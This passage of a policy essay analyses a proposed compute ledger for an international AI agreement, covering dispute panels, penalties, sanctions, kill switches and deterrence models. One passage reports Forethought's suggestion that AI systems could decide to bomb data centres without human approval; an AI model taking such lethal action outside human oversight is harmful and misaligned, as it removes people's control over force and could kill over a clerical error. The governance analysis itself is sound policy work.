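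It fails an honest government whose chips have really vanished. For example, a bankrupt reseller may have dumped its stock in a landfill, leaving no traceable remains. Such a government should be able to invite the verifier to search wherever it likes, as South Africa did. If a thorough search finds nothing, the presumption that the chips are in the country becomes much weaker, and the panel could move the remaining charge to the pool that all parties share. The other parties would then bear part of the charge, so they would have a reason to insist on a thorough search.

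The verifier often can't present intelligence about a hidden site without exposing the source. MIRI's draft makes this worse. It includes a promise to protect secrets and whistleblowers' identities, but it requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Washington submitted intelligence about a secret Chinese site, Beijing would be entitled to read it, so each power would probably keep its best evidence to itself.

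One solution is to use intelligence to choose where to inspect and to base the ruling on what inspectors find. The IAEA tried this in 1993, when it demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea that American satellite photographs had pointed to. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal was itself a visible breach, so the photographs did not have to prove what was in the sites. Under the ledger, a similar refusal should leave the charge in place.

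### Presuming a motive

Article II of MIRI's draft takes its presumption about motive almost word for word from the earlier draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Under that earlier draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence."

Under Article II, the verifier has already established that a forbidden project exists and presumes only the motive. This spares the parties an argument about whether a banned training run was really meant for weather forecasting. Under the continuous-use presumption, the verifier knows only that chips are missing and presumes that they are in continuous use. But the state can rebut that charge with evidence, whereas Article II offers no way to rebut the presumed motive.

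Combining the two presumptions would be dangerous. The parties could presume that State A's 8,000 chips were running, treat the resulting compute as unauthorised development because it exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, and then presume that the aim was superintelligence. Article XII of both drafts allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort against such projects. It requires "credible evidence", but a government that wanted to attack could cite the ledger, and State A might then face an air strike over broken chips. A treaty that contained both presumptions should state that a ledger entry is not evidence of a training run and can't trigger Article II.

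### Honest errors and convenient ones

If 8,000 chips are missing, inspectors can't tell from the number alone whether they were stolen, miscounted or diverted by the military. A cheating government will claim that missing chips broke if inspectors always accept that explanation, but if inspectors treat every discrepancy as cheating, honest governments will face constant accusations and may leave the agreement.

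An agreed allowance for chip failures would help. If chips at declared sites normally fail at 2 per cent a year, a state with 300,000 declared chips should report about 6,000 failures annually. If it reported 9,000, inspectors would ask about the extra 3,000. A state could still cheat within the allowance by reporting 6,000 failures when only 5,000 chips had failed, and keeping 1,000 working chips each year. Inspectors can prevent this by asking to see a random sample of the chips reported as failed.

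The parties should also agree beforehand how an inquiry escalates, for example from checking records to inspecting remains to visiting the site. Ideally, the inquiry would find either error or concealment. Some inquiries will find neither, and the charge would then stand.

The parties must still decide how large a gap has to be before they charge anyone. Suppose 100 states have joined. Ninety hide nothing and ten hide 10,000 chips each. After allowing for normal breakage, the verifier's estimate for each state has a standard error of 5,000 chips. The average results for different thresholds would be:

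| Gap that triggers a charge | Cheats charged (of 10) | Innocent states charged (of 90) | Innocent share of those charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | 8.4 | 14.3 | 63 per cent |
| 8,250 chips | 6.4 | 4.5 | 41 per cent |
| 10,000 chips | 5.0 | 2.0 | 29 per cent |
| 15,000 chips | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7 per cent |

At the lowest threshold, most of the cheats are caught, but nearly two-thirds of the states charged are innocent. At the highest, innocent states are almost never charged, but more than eight of the ten cheats are missed. Over ten years, an honest state would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one wrongful charge if the threshold were 8,250 chips and errors were independent from year to year.

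Better records help more than any choice of threshold. If the standard error fell to 2,500 chips, a threshold of 5,000 would catch 9.8 of the ten cheats and charge only two innocent states.

Statisticians can calculate this table, but governments have to choose a row from it. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

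A compute agreement could make the choice easier by setting two thresholds. Crossing the lower one would trigger a ledger entry, which a state could clear by presenting chips or records. Nobody could allege a breach until a much higher threshold was crossed. An innocent state would then have to deal with paperwork fairly often, but it would very rarely be accused of a breach.

### Who decides

When State A says the crates were sealed all along and its rival disagrees, someone has to rule. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States and China could therefore each cancel any charge against themselves, while a smaller state could not. The same rule lets either of them block a challenge inspection in its own territory.

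The draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, so the accused can't block the vote alone. The accused can still obstruct the inspection later, because both drafts require the inspected party to approve the inspectors. The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection harder to vote down, since it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

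Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that such powers go unused because states don't invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and they propose that anomalies in compute data should trigger inspections automatically. The ledger would work similarly, since the charge comes from a subtraction and no government has to make the accusation. But someone would still have to define the trigger, which they acknowledge is future work.

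Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, largely leaves open how the countries would settle a dispute. In one scene, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, American ones want to ban it, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. "They bargain and threaten", and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. A critic on LessWrong objects that the deal is incomplete because the plan explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. The critic suspects the gap exists because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

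One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea, but that even muddling through case by case, with research in the open, would be a significant improvement on the present. That defence is reasonable for rare questions about which research to ban, where nobody can write the rules in advance, but it works less well for the ledger. Disputes over charges would be mostly factual and too frequent for two presidents to negotiate each one.

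Because these questions are narrow, governments may be willing to let outsiders answer them. In 1981, little more than a year after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague. Each country appointed three of the nine judges, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal settled thousands of claims. A ledger panel could be smaller, with one expert chosen by the charged state, one by the verifier, and a third drawn by lot from a list that all parties approved beforehand.

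A neutral secretariat would be unusual in an agreement between two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. Multilateral treaties used an outside or treaty-created body about half the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. A ledger that charges Malaysia, Taiwan and State A as well as the two great powers is more like the multilateral treaties.

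The panel's rulings would also need protection from the veto. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A compute agreement could adopt the same rule. State A's refund and its remaining charge of 218 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then stand unless the whole council agreed to reject them. A government could still get around this rule by blocking appointments to the panel, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case. To guard against this, the treaty should name the first list of experts and keep them in office until the parties agree on their successors.

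## Consequences attached to a state's balance

After the panel's ruling, State A still has 218 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the ledger. This balance has no effect unless the parties attach a consequence to it, and no draft agreement sets one for missing chips. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can order extra monitoring, take hardware away, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force, but only after finding a violation. A ledger entry that implies no breach triggers none of these measures, so the parties need to agree on separate consequences for ledger balances.

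| Consequence | Who must act | Can the charged state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The verifier | Only if it can veto the verifier |
| More inspections | The council and the host state | Yes, by refusing entry |
| Deduction from the allowance | The verifier, then the charged state | It can refuse to switch chips off, but only in plain view |
| Withheld chip deliveries | Governments of chip-making countries | No, unless it makes its own chips |
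| Payment or deposit | The charged state, or whoever holds the deposit | It can refuse to pay, but can't stop the loss of a deposit |
| Equal expansion by rivals | The rivals | No |
| Suspension | The other parties, by vote | Not if the treaty denies it a veto |
| Coercive action | Any state willing to take the risk | Only by deterring or defeating the attack |

### Publicity and closer inspection

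Publishing the balance costs almost nothing, and companies might respond before any government did. A distributor that reads that State A cannot account for 8,000 chips has a reason to vet its next customer there more carefully. But the council veto in MIRI's draft would let the United States or China keep its own balance secret, so the treaty would have to make publication automatic.

Closer inspection is the natural next step, since the complaint is that nobody knows where the chips are. State A might have to update its register every month instead of every 90 days. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows inspectors to require that a state move its declared chips into fewer buildings, which would free inspection staff to look for undeclared chips. The treaty could also lift the yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections for a state with a large balance. State A can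 still refuse to admit inspectors, in which case the charge remains and grows.

### Deducting the charge from the allowance

Suppose State A may use 10²⁷ FLOP a year for AI development, excluding what it uses to run existing systems. The verifier could deduct the charge from this allowance, either one-for-one or at a penalty rate. MIRI's draft has no such allowance, so a deduction suits an agreement that rations compute between countries. The table uses a penalty rate of 1.3 and gives all amounts in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the full allowance is 10.

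| Missing H100-equivalents | Utilisation | Charge for one year | Allowance left, one-for-one | Allowance left at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (low) | 40 per cent | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 20,000 (median) | 40 per cent | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 48,000 (high) | 40 per cent | 6.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 48,000 (high) | 100 per cent | 15.1 | −5.1 | −9.7 |

Under a one-for-one deduction based on the median estimate of missing chips, State A switches off 20,000 of its declared chips for a year. At the penalty rate, it switches off 26,000. Inspectors can easily check that a chip is off, so if State A refused, they could prove the violation without relying on an estimate.

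The bottom row shows that cautious assumptions can produce a debt a state can never clear by giving up compute. State A would owe more than its whole allowance, and if the chips stayed missing it would incur the same debt again the following year. With no legal compute left, it would have little reason to stay in the agreement. A sensible rule would cap the deduction at perhaps half the allowance in any year and carry the remainder forward.

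After the panel's refund, deducting the balance of 218 × 10²⁴ FLOP one-for-one would leave State A with 782 × 10²⁴, and deducting it at the penalty rate would leave about 717 × 10²⁴. The difference of 65 × 10²⁴ FLOP is what about 5,200 H100-equivalents could perform in a year. This extra deduction doesn't offset any compute that the verifier thinks State A could have used, so it is only a punishment, and State A may just have lost track of some crates. The parties would do better to deduct estimated charges one-for-one and keep the penalty rate for states that inspectors catch hiding chips.

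The appropriate exchange rate depends partly on when the deduction is made. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, 10²⁶ FLOP next year will achieve as much as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today. By that measure, a one-for-one deduction made a year late is already a stiff penalty. But it would hardly matter to a government that had secretly built a decisive military system in the meantime.

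### Kyoto's 1.3 tonnes

The penalty rate comes from the Kyoto Protocol, whose compliance system is the closest precedent for this scheme. From 2008 to 2012, most developed countries had a fixed budget of greenhouse gas emissions. After the final review of its accounts, a country that had exceeded its budget got 100 days to buy allowances from others. If it was still over budget, the enforcement branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next budget for each excess tonne, suspend its right to sell allowances and demand a plan for meeting its limit. The branch's ten members sat as individuals and decided by a three-quarters majority, so the country concerned had no veto.

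The branch never imposed the 1.3 deduction. Every country that stayed in the protocol with a target for the first period met it, some by buying credits abroad. The branch was more willing to suspend countries for poor record-keeping. In April 2008 it barred Greece from emissions trading because the Greek system for estimating emissions fell short of the rules, and nobody had to show that Greece had emitted too much. It readmitted Greece that November. This is encouraging for a ledger, whose charges also begin with inadequate records.

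Canada's case is much less encouraging. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that the alternative was to send C$14 billion to other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, after the year's notice that the protocol required. This was about two weeks before the first period ended and well before the final accounts were due, so the committee never made a deduction.

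Japan, Russia and New Zealand didn't need to leave to avoid a deduction. They took no targets for the second period, so the committee would have had no budget to deduct from. The amendment containing the second set of targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

A state can escape a deduction from its future allowance by declining that allowance or negotiating a larger one. A compute agreement should therefore deduct from the current allowance and fix allowances for many years ahead. It also has to attach serious consequences to withdrawal, which the Kyoto Protocol did not do.

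### Withholding new chips

Suppliers can impose a consequence without the charged state's cooperation by withholding chips. The nearest official example is the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and capped each middle-tier country at roughly 50,000 H100s. According to Rhodium Group, the eighteen close partners in the top tier could import freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries in the bottom tier faced an effective ban. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

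If State A had a cap of 50,000 chips and 20,000 were missing, the supplier could deliver 30,000 and release the rest as the missing chips were found. The Diffusion Framework had no such mechanism. The US government set caps according to how much it trusted each group of countries, and a country could not raise its cap by accounting for its chips.

The rule's withdrawal shows that one government can abandon its own policy more quickly than many supplier states could abandon a treaty. Rhodium Group objected that some of the rule's caps and ratios defied market logic and that its tiers split the European Union's internal market. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged relations with them.

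Under Article VI of the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, AI chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders carry a presumption of denial. This mechanism could be adapted by adding a middle category for states with an uncleared balance. Neither presumption would apply to their purchases, so they would have to justify each one.

China could partly escape this because it makes its own AI chips. Suppliers could try to slow its factories, but Rhodium Group found early in 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands would not stop their firms from servicing chip-making machines already in China. It also found that advance notice had weakened American controls on high-bandwidth memory. The press reported the plan six months ahead, and Huawei used the time to stockpile. The ledger's dispute procedure would take about four months, which would give a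 state ample time to stockpile chips. So suppliers would have to hold back the disputed number of chips from the day of the provisional entry and release them if the state won.

### Payments and deposits

At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million. A fine of that size would hurt a poor country but have little effect on the United States or China, so money is a bad measure of the danger. The charged state can also refuse to pay.

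The European Union has tried something similar. Under rules from 1997, a euro country that persisted with an excessive budget deficit would have to lodge an interest-free deposit of up to 0.5 per cent of its GDP, which would normally become a fine after two years. In November 2003, when France and Germany were both heading towards this stage, the finance ministers put the procedure on hold. The EU has never fined a government for its deficit, but in 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million for misreported deficit figures from the region of Valencia. As with Greece under Kyoto, governments found it easier to penalise false or faulty accounts than the excess itself.

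A deposit works better if someone other than the state already holds it. When the United States and Iran set up their claims tribunal in 1981, they put $1 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account to pay successful American claimants. Iran could not stop those payments, but it also had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, and in the 1990s it stopped doing so. Parties to a compute agreement would therefore need to collect the full deposit at the start. They could ask for chips, stored in a third country, instead of money, since a state short of compute would miss chips more than money.

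### Letting rivals catch up

The parties could also let State A's rivals use as much extra compute as State A might be hiding. State A could not block this, and its rivals would use the extra compute willingly.

Before the Second World War, three naval powers relaxed a shared limit because they suspected an outsider of exceeding it. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that released them if an outsider built bigger ones. In February 1938 they asked Japan, which had walked out of the talks, for an assurance that it was keeping within the limit, and Japan refused. They treated the refusal as confirmation that Japan was exceeding the limit and raised their own to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

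The result was also a larger arms race, and the numbers are worse for compute. If nine rivals each added 252 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match State A's first-year charge, they would gain nearly 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of real compute in response to chips that may have been thrown away. This would defeat the purpose of a halt like MIRI's, because any project that succeeds endangers everyone, whoever runs it. It is more tolerable in an agreement mainly concerned with the balance of power, but even there the rivals should share one expansion among them.

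### Suspension and the cost of leaving

Suspension takes away a state's rights under the agreement but leaves its duties in place. In April 2021, after investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. Syria still had to admit inspectors. Suspension would suit the ledger better than expulsion, which would end the inspections that might find a state's chips. Under MIRI's draft, the council could not suspend either great power, because those two states are its only members and it acts by consensus.

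A state facing suspension may decide to leave, as Canada left Kyoto. Article XV of MIRI's draft is meant to discourage this. The departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the council's control or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties. Canada gave up nothing comparable. They concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a state determined to build superintelligence might refuse to hand anything over.

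They mention stronger methods that they left out of the draft. Each great power could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of the eight proposals they compared. But a switch installed at a declared site can't disable a chip that disappeared before the switch was installed.

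### Sabotage and force

Article XII of both drafts permits sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to do so. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

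Under MIRI's draft, the council needs China's consent to impose extra inspections on China as a penalty, but the United States can bomb a Chinese data centre without anyone's consent. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but Washington could veto a finding against itself. A worried government would have few options between complaining and attacking. The other draft partly fills this gap. Its 15-member council votes by majority, so it could order milder measures over the accused state's objections or condemn an unjustified attack.

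The AI Futures Project presents "mutually assured compute destruction", a standing threat to each side's hardware, as a deliberate part of the Plan A deal. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the mechanism in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If China detects that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres.

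Forethought doubts that either side would destroy the other's data centres. China would hesitate because it would lose its own, just as nuclear powers hold back for fear of retaliation. China would also end up relatively weaker. In Plan A's 2040 the two countries hold 35 and 20 per cent of the world's compute, but the reserves that would survive are divided as compute was before the deal, when the American share was ten times China's. To prevent a quick recovery, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

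Hesitation would be dangerous because the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2040, runaway AI self-improvement would go about 600 times faster than without the extra hardware, so a year's progress might take a day. Forethought therefore suggests a possible fix, in which highly reliable AI systems could decide to bomb data centres without human approval. If such a system relied on the ledger, a clerical error like Epoch AI's double-counting of Oracle's chips could start the bombing.

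Friedman adds that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign countries with their own interests. Either government might object to foreign missiles or demolition charges on its soil, and carrying out the threat would also require its consent.

As a response to missing chips, the arrangement has a simpler defect in that it destroys the declared hardware and leaves the hidden hardware intact. If State A were secretly running 20,000 chips, destroying everybody else's compute would make those chips much more valuable.

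The "continue" messages could serve a milder purpose, though. A rival or a neutral body could withhold them from 20,000 of State A's declared chips until the missing chips were found. This would enforce the one-for-one deduction without State A's cooperation, and it would be reversible. It would require strict rules about who may withhold the messages, since a hostile government could otherwise shut down a competitor's industry over a disputed count.

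"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a doctrine published in 2025, needs no treaty. It predicts that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI will provoke preventive sabotage from its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. It holds that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. The charged state has no procedure for objecting and can only defend itself or threaten to retaliate. However, saboteurs need a target, and the ledger exists because nobody knows where the chips are. The threat is therefore much more credible against a huge, visible project than against 80 containers of 100 chips each.

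### Whether an estimate can justify force

On one view, a state's balance can sometimes justify force without proof of a violation, because the harm from waiting may be unlimited. State A's missing chips could reach the banned level in about 35 hours, so inspectors who waited for proof might find only a finished model. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and on that view a government need not be certain before it acts. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after the chief UN inspector reported that it was not cooperating, without first establishing that it still had a particular weapon. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for Article XII.

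A charge is also the wrong kind of evidence to justify an attack under Article XII. It measures what hardware could have done, while the article concerns what somebody is doing or about to do. Every large country will also be missing some chips, even if the search goes as well as Plan A expects. If missing chips alone justified an attack, the United States and China could each lawfully attack the other on the first day.

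Even when the gap is large, an attack on a charged state would probably miss the kind of project it was meant to stop. Take the earlier example of 100 states, ten of which hide 10,000 chips each. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, the ledger charges seven states on average, and five of them are cheating. Suppose that one in ten cheating states is trying to build superintelligence and the others want the chips for business or ordinary military work. An attack on a charged state would then hit a superintelligence project about once in 14 attempts, assuming the attackers could find it.

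International courts have required more than that. In April 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the US Navy retaliated by attacking Iranian oil platforms. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for the mine. Even though a ship had been damaged, the court found the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and therefore not enough to justify the attack as self-defence.

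The second answer is stronger when the charge is the only evidence. The argument from irreversible harm is a serious one, but it supports acting early against a dangerous project, and an estimate of missing chips doesn't identify one. A large charge does justify a demand for entry. If State A then refused, and satellite images or an informant pointed to a particular building with the power supply of a data centre, other governments might have a case for sabotage. That case would rest on the building and the refusal, and the charge would only be the reason anyone had looked there. The treaty could therefore let a state lose its chip deliveries and even its vote based on the ledger, but require separate evidence of a particular project at a particular place before anybody used force.

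## How the rule changes what states want to do

Long before force becomes an issue, each government has to decide whether to declare its chips or hide them. The charge should make governments more likely to declare them. Economists have studied similar decisions by thieves, drivers and fare dodgers since the 1960s, and much of their work applies here. But unlike a fare dodger, a government can also renegotiate the rules or leave the agreement.

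### Becker's calculation

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. If the chance of conviction is p, the gain is Y and the punishment is f, the offender expects

*p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk this comes to Y − pf, so a one-in-five chance of losing 20 deters as much as a certain loss of 4. People who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and people who dislike risk do the opposite. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

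Catching offenders costs money, while a harsher sentence can look free. A government that wants to save money might therefore catch few people and punish them very harshly, as Becker notes English-speaking countries tended to do in the 18th and 19th centuries. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive.

An agreement that punishes only proven violations has the same problem. Inspectors will find few hidden chips, so the penalty has to be severe to deter cheating, and governments hesitate to impose severe penalties on a powerful state. The charge is smaller than such a penalty but much more likely to be applied, because nobody has to find the chips first.

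### A model of the choice

No draft agreement or economics paper contains the following model, which adds the charge to Becker's comparison. A state declares its chips if

*declared value > hidden value − e × charge − q × penalty*

Declared value is what the chips are worth to the state when it uses them openly and within the agreed limits. Hidden value is what they are worth when it uses them in secret, which is usually more because they can do forbidden work. The variable e is the share of hidden chips that the verifier's estimate captures, and q is the chance that somebody discovers the hidden chips. The penalty is what the state suffers if that happens. The values and the penalty are in the same arbitrary unit, and the numbers below are invented.

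| | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | 10 | 10 |
| Expected charge (0.6 × 5) | 0 | −3 |
| Expected penalty (0.2 × 20) | −4 | −4 |
| Total from hiding | 6 | 3 |
| Total from declaring | 4 | 4 |
| Better choice | Hide | Declare |

Without the charge, hiding compute is worth 2 more to the state than declaring it, so the expected charge must exceed 2 to change the decision. Raising the penalty from 20 to 35 would work as well as the charge if the state believed the other governments would impose it.

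The result is sensitive to the numbers. The state would hide the chips despite the charge if the estimate captured less than 40 per cent of them, or if their secret use was worth more than 11. A government that expected hidden chips to give it military supremacy might value them at 100. Deterring it would take a charge of more than 150, or thirty times as large, which no state would agree to.

An agreement can also lower the hidden value. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects in Plan A. The AI Futures Project would make all AI research public, so a covert project could copy every advance. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant explains that the plan therefore limits progress in algorithms and lets declared compute grow, since a covert project can't copy compute. A halt like the one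 in MIRI's draft lowers the hidden value less, because even a slow covert project eventually gets ahead when everyone else has stopped.

The charge probably has its greatest effect on governments that are not hiding any compute themselves but have never searched very hard for it. It gives them a reason to search, because every covert chip the police find reduces the charge. Otherwise, a search costs money and can only produce embarrassing discoveries.

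### Careful states and busy ones

Smugglers will be responsible for many of the missing chips, but the state is charged for them. The charge can therefore affect smuggling only by changing what the government does about it, so it matters whether the state is charged for every missing chip or only for those it was careless about.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) compares the two approaches using traffic accidents. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take proper care owe nothing if they hit a pedestrian. They drive carefully, but they have no reason to drive less, even though each extra mile adds to the danger. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident, so they also give up trips that are worth less to them than the harm they can expect to cause. Taxi firms would raise their fares to cover the cost, and people would take fewer taxis.

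Due diligence works like the negligence rule. Suppose that a trading hub handles 100,000 AI chips a year and that 1 per cent vanish despite good customs controls. If the trade doubles, 2,000 chips vanish instead of 1,000. Under due diligence, the government owes nothing in either case. Under a strict charge, it has a reason to care about the size of the trade as well as the quality of its controls. The government could pass the cost on to importers. At about $31,000 for an H100, a levy of roughly $310 on each imported chip would cover replacing the 1 per cent that vanish.

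Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argued that courts are wrong to require the activity to be uncommon. Server trading is common in dozens of countries, so a treaty that borrowed the courts' usual test might exempt the trade through which chips go missing.

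Shavell deliberately kept his 1980 analysis narrow. He assumed that everyone is indifferent to risk and that running the legal system costs nothing, and he left out who ends up richer or poorer. He also proved that when victims can reduce accidents too, no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives, because each side would have to bear the whole loss and a court can only divide it.

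If the host state bears the whole charge for covert compute, the state that exported the chips has no reason to restrain sales to dubious buyers. The parties could instead charge both states the full amount, since nobody receives the charge as compensation. The verifier would then have to count the missing compute only once in the world total. Charging both states in full would be harsh on both governments, and the exporter's government would probably refuse.

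### Inspectors who announce their methods

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and someone who may be breaking the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field back to arms control problems of the 1960s. In the version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies to disarmament treaties, a state gets 0 if it complies, gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if inspectors catch it. It complies when the chance of escaping detection is below

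*1 ÷ (1 + d/b)*

Without the charge, the state in the example above gains 6 by hiding its chips rather than declaring them if nobody finds out, and loses 14 if somebody does. The formula gives 0.7, so inspectors must discover at least 30 per cent of hidden stocks. With the charge, the gain falls to 3 and the loss rises to 17. The formula then gives 0.85, so inspectors need to discover only 15 per cent, half the rate required without the charge.

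False alarms weaken this effect, because an honest state that may be charged anyway has less to gain from honesty. In the earlier example with 100 states, a threshold of 5,000 missing chips led to charges against 84 per cent of the cheats and 16 per cent of the honest states, so hiding chips raised the chance of a charge by 68 percentage points. If the penalty from a charge is 5, hiding chips adds 3.4 to a state's expected penalty, well above the 2 needed for deterrence. With a threshold of 15,000 chips, it adds only 0.8, so states gain by hiding chips. Of the thresholds in that example, the one that deters best also leads to charges against the largest number of honest states.

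Whether the inspector commits in advance also affects whether a state complies. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, an inspector who decides case by case whether to verify can't get a state to comply all the time. If the state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop, and then the state would cheat. Avenhaus then changes the game so that the inspector always verifies and credibly announces how sensitive its alarm will be. At the right sensitivity, the state's best response is to comply.

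A ledger with a published formula and automatic entries comes close to that arrangement. If a council bargained over each charge, outcomes would again be decided case by case, and states would have a reason to gamble on the council being lenient.

### Charges that fall on someone else

The charge deters a state only if that state pays it. Suppose that 50 parties share every charge equally. A state that hides its chips adds 3 to the total charge but pays only 0.06 itself, so hiding is worth 5.94 and declaring is worth 4. The state also pays a share of the charges for other states' hidden chips, but it pays this whether or not it hides its own, so the amount doesn't affect its choice.

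If all 50 states reason this way, they all hide their chips and each ends up with 3, instead of the 4 each would have had if all had declared them. Sharing the charge in proportion to declared compute helps only a little. The United States, with about 54 per cent of the world's capacity, would bear 1.62 of the charge for its own hidden chips, and hiding would still be worth 4.38.

Smuggling causes the same failure under the custody rule. If a government smuggles in chips through a front company in Malaysia, e is zero for that government and hiding is worth 6, as if there were no charge. The government bears the charge only if the verifier later transfers it from Malaysia. The rule still gives Malaysia a strong reason to watch its exporters, which may be most of the rule's benefit.

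### Hidden chips that are already on the bill

Under the continuous-use presumption, a state is charged the same amount whether its hidden chips run all year or sit unused, so once it has decided to hide them, it may as well run them. Economists call this a failure of marginal deterrence, meaning that the penalty does not discourage the more serious offense any more than the lesser one.

Suppose a military keeps chips at a secret base and will never declare them. If it leaves them idle, they are worth 1 as a reserve, or −6 after the expected charge and penalty. If it runs them, the total is 3. A separate penalty for proven use could make leaving them idle the better choice, but at a 20 per cent chance of discovery it would have to exceed 45, over twice the penalty for hiding the chips. If inspectors could prove use in only half of the cases they discovered, it would have to exceed 90.

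Governments hesitate to impose severe, unlikely penalties like these, so the separate penalty is at best a partial remedy. Chips in use also draw power and give off heat, which makes them easier to find, and that may restrain a cautious military more than the treaty does. The refund for chips that were provably idle also helps, but only with a state that expects to disclose them eventually.

Such a state needs a safe way to report hidden chips. Suppose a new government discovers chips that its predecessor hid. If it reports them and incurs the full penalty, it ends up with 4 − 20, or −16. If it says nothing, it can expect 3, so it would not report them. If the treaty waives the penalty for chips that a state reports itself, reporting is worth 4 and becomes the better choice.

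But cheats could plan on using the amnesty. If advance warning of inspections let officials confess in time in half of cases, the chance of a penalty would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. Hiding would then be worth 5, and more states would try it. The amnesty should therefore end when the verifier first asks about a site or a batch of chips. It should cancel the penalty but leave past charges in place, apart from the usual refund for proven idle time.

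Competition law offers some evidence that immunity encourages confession. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The guarantee works because each member fears that another will confess first. A hidden data centre also depends on several parties, such as the reseller, the shipping company and the operator, who could give each other away. A state acting entirely through its own army would face much less of that pressure.

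### Leaving with a debt

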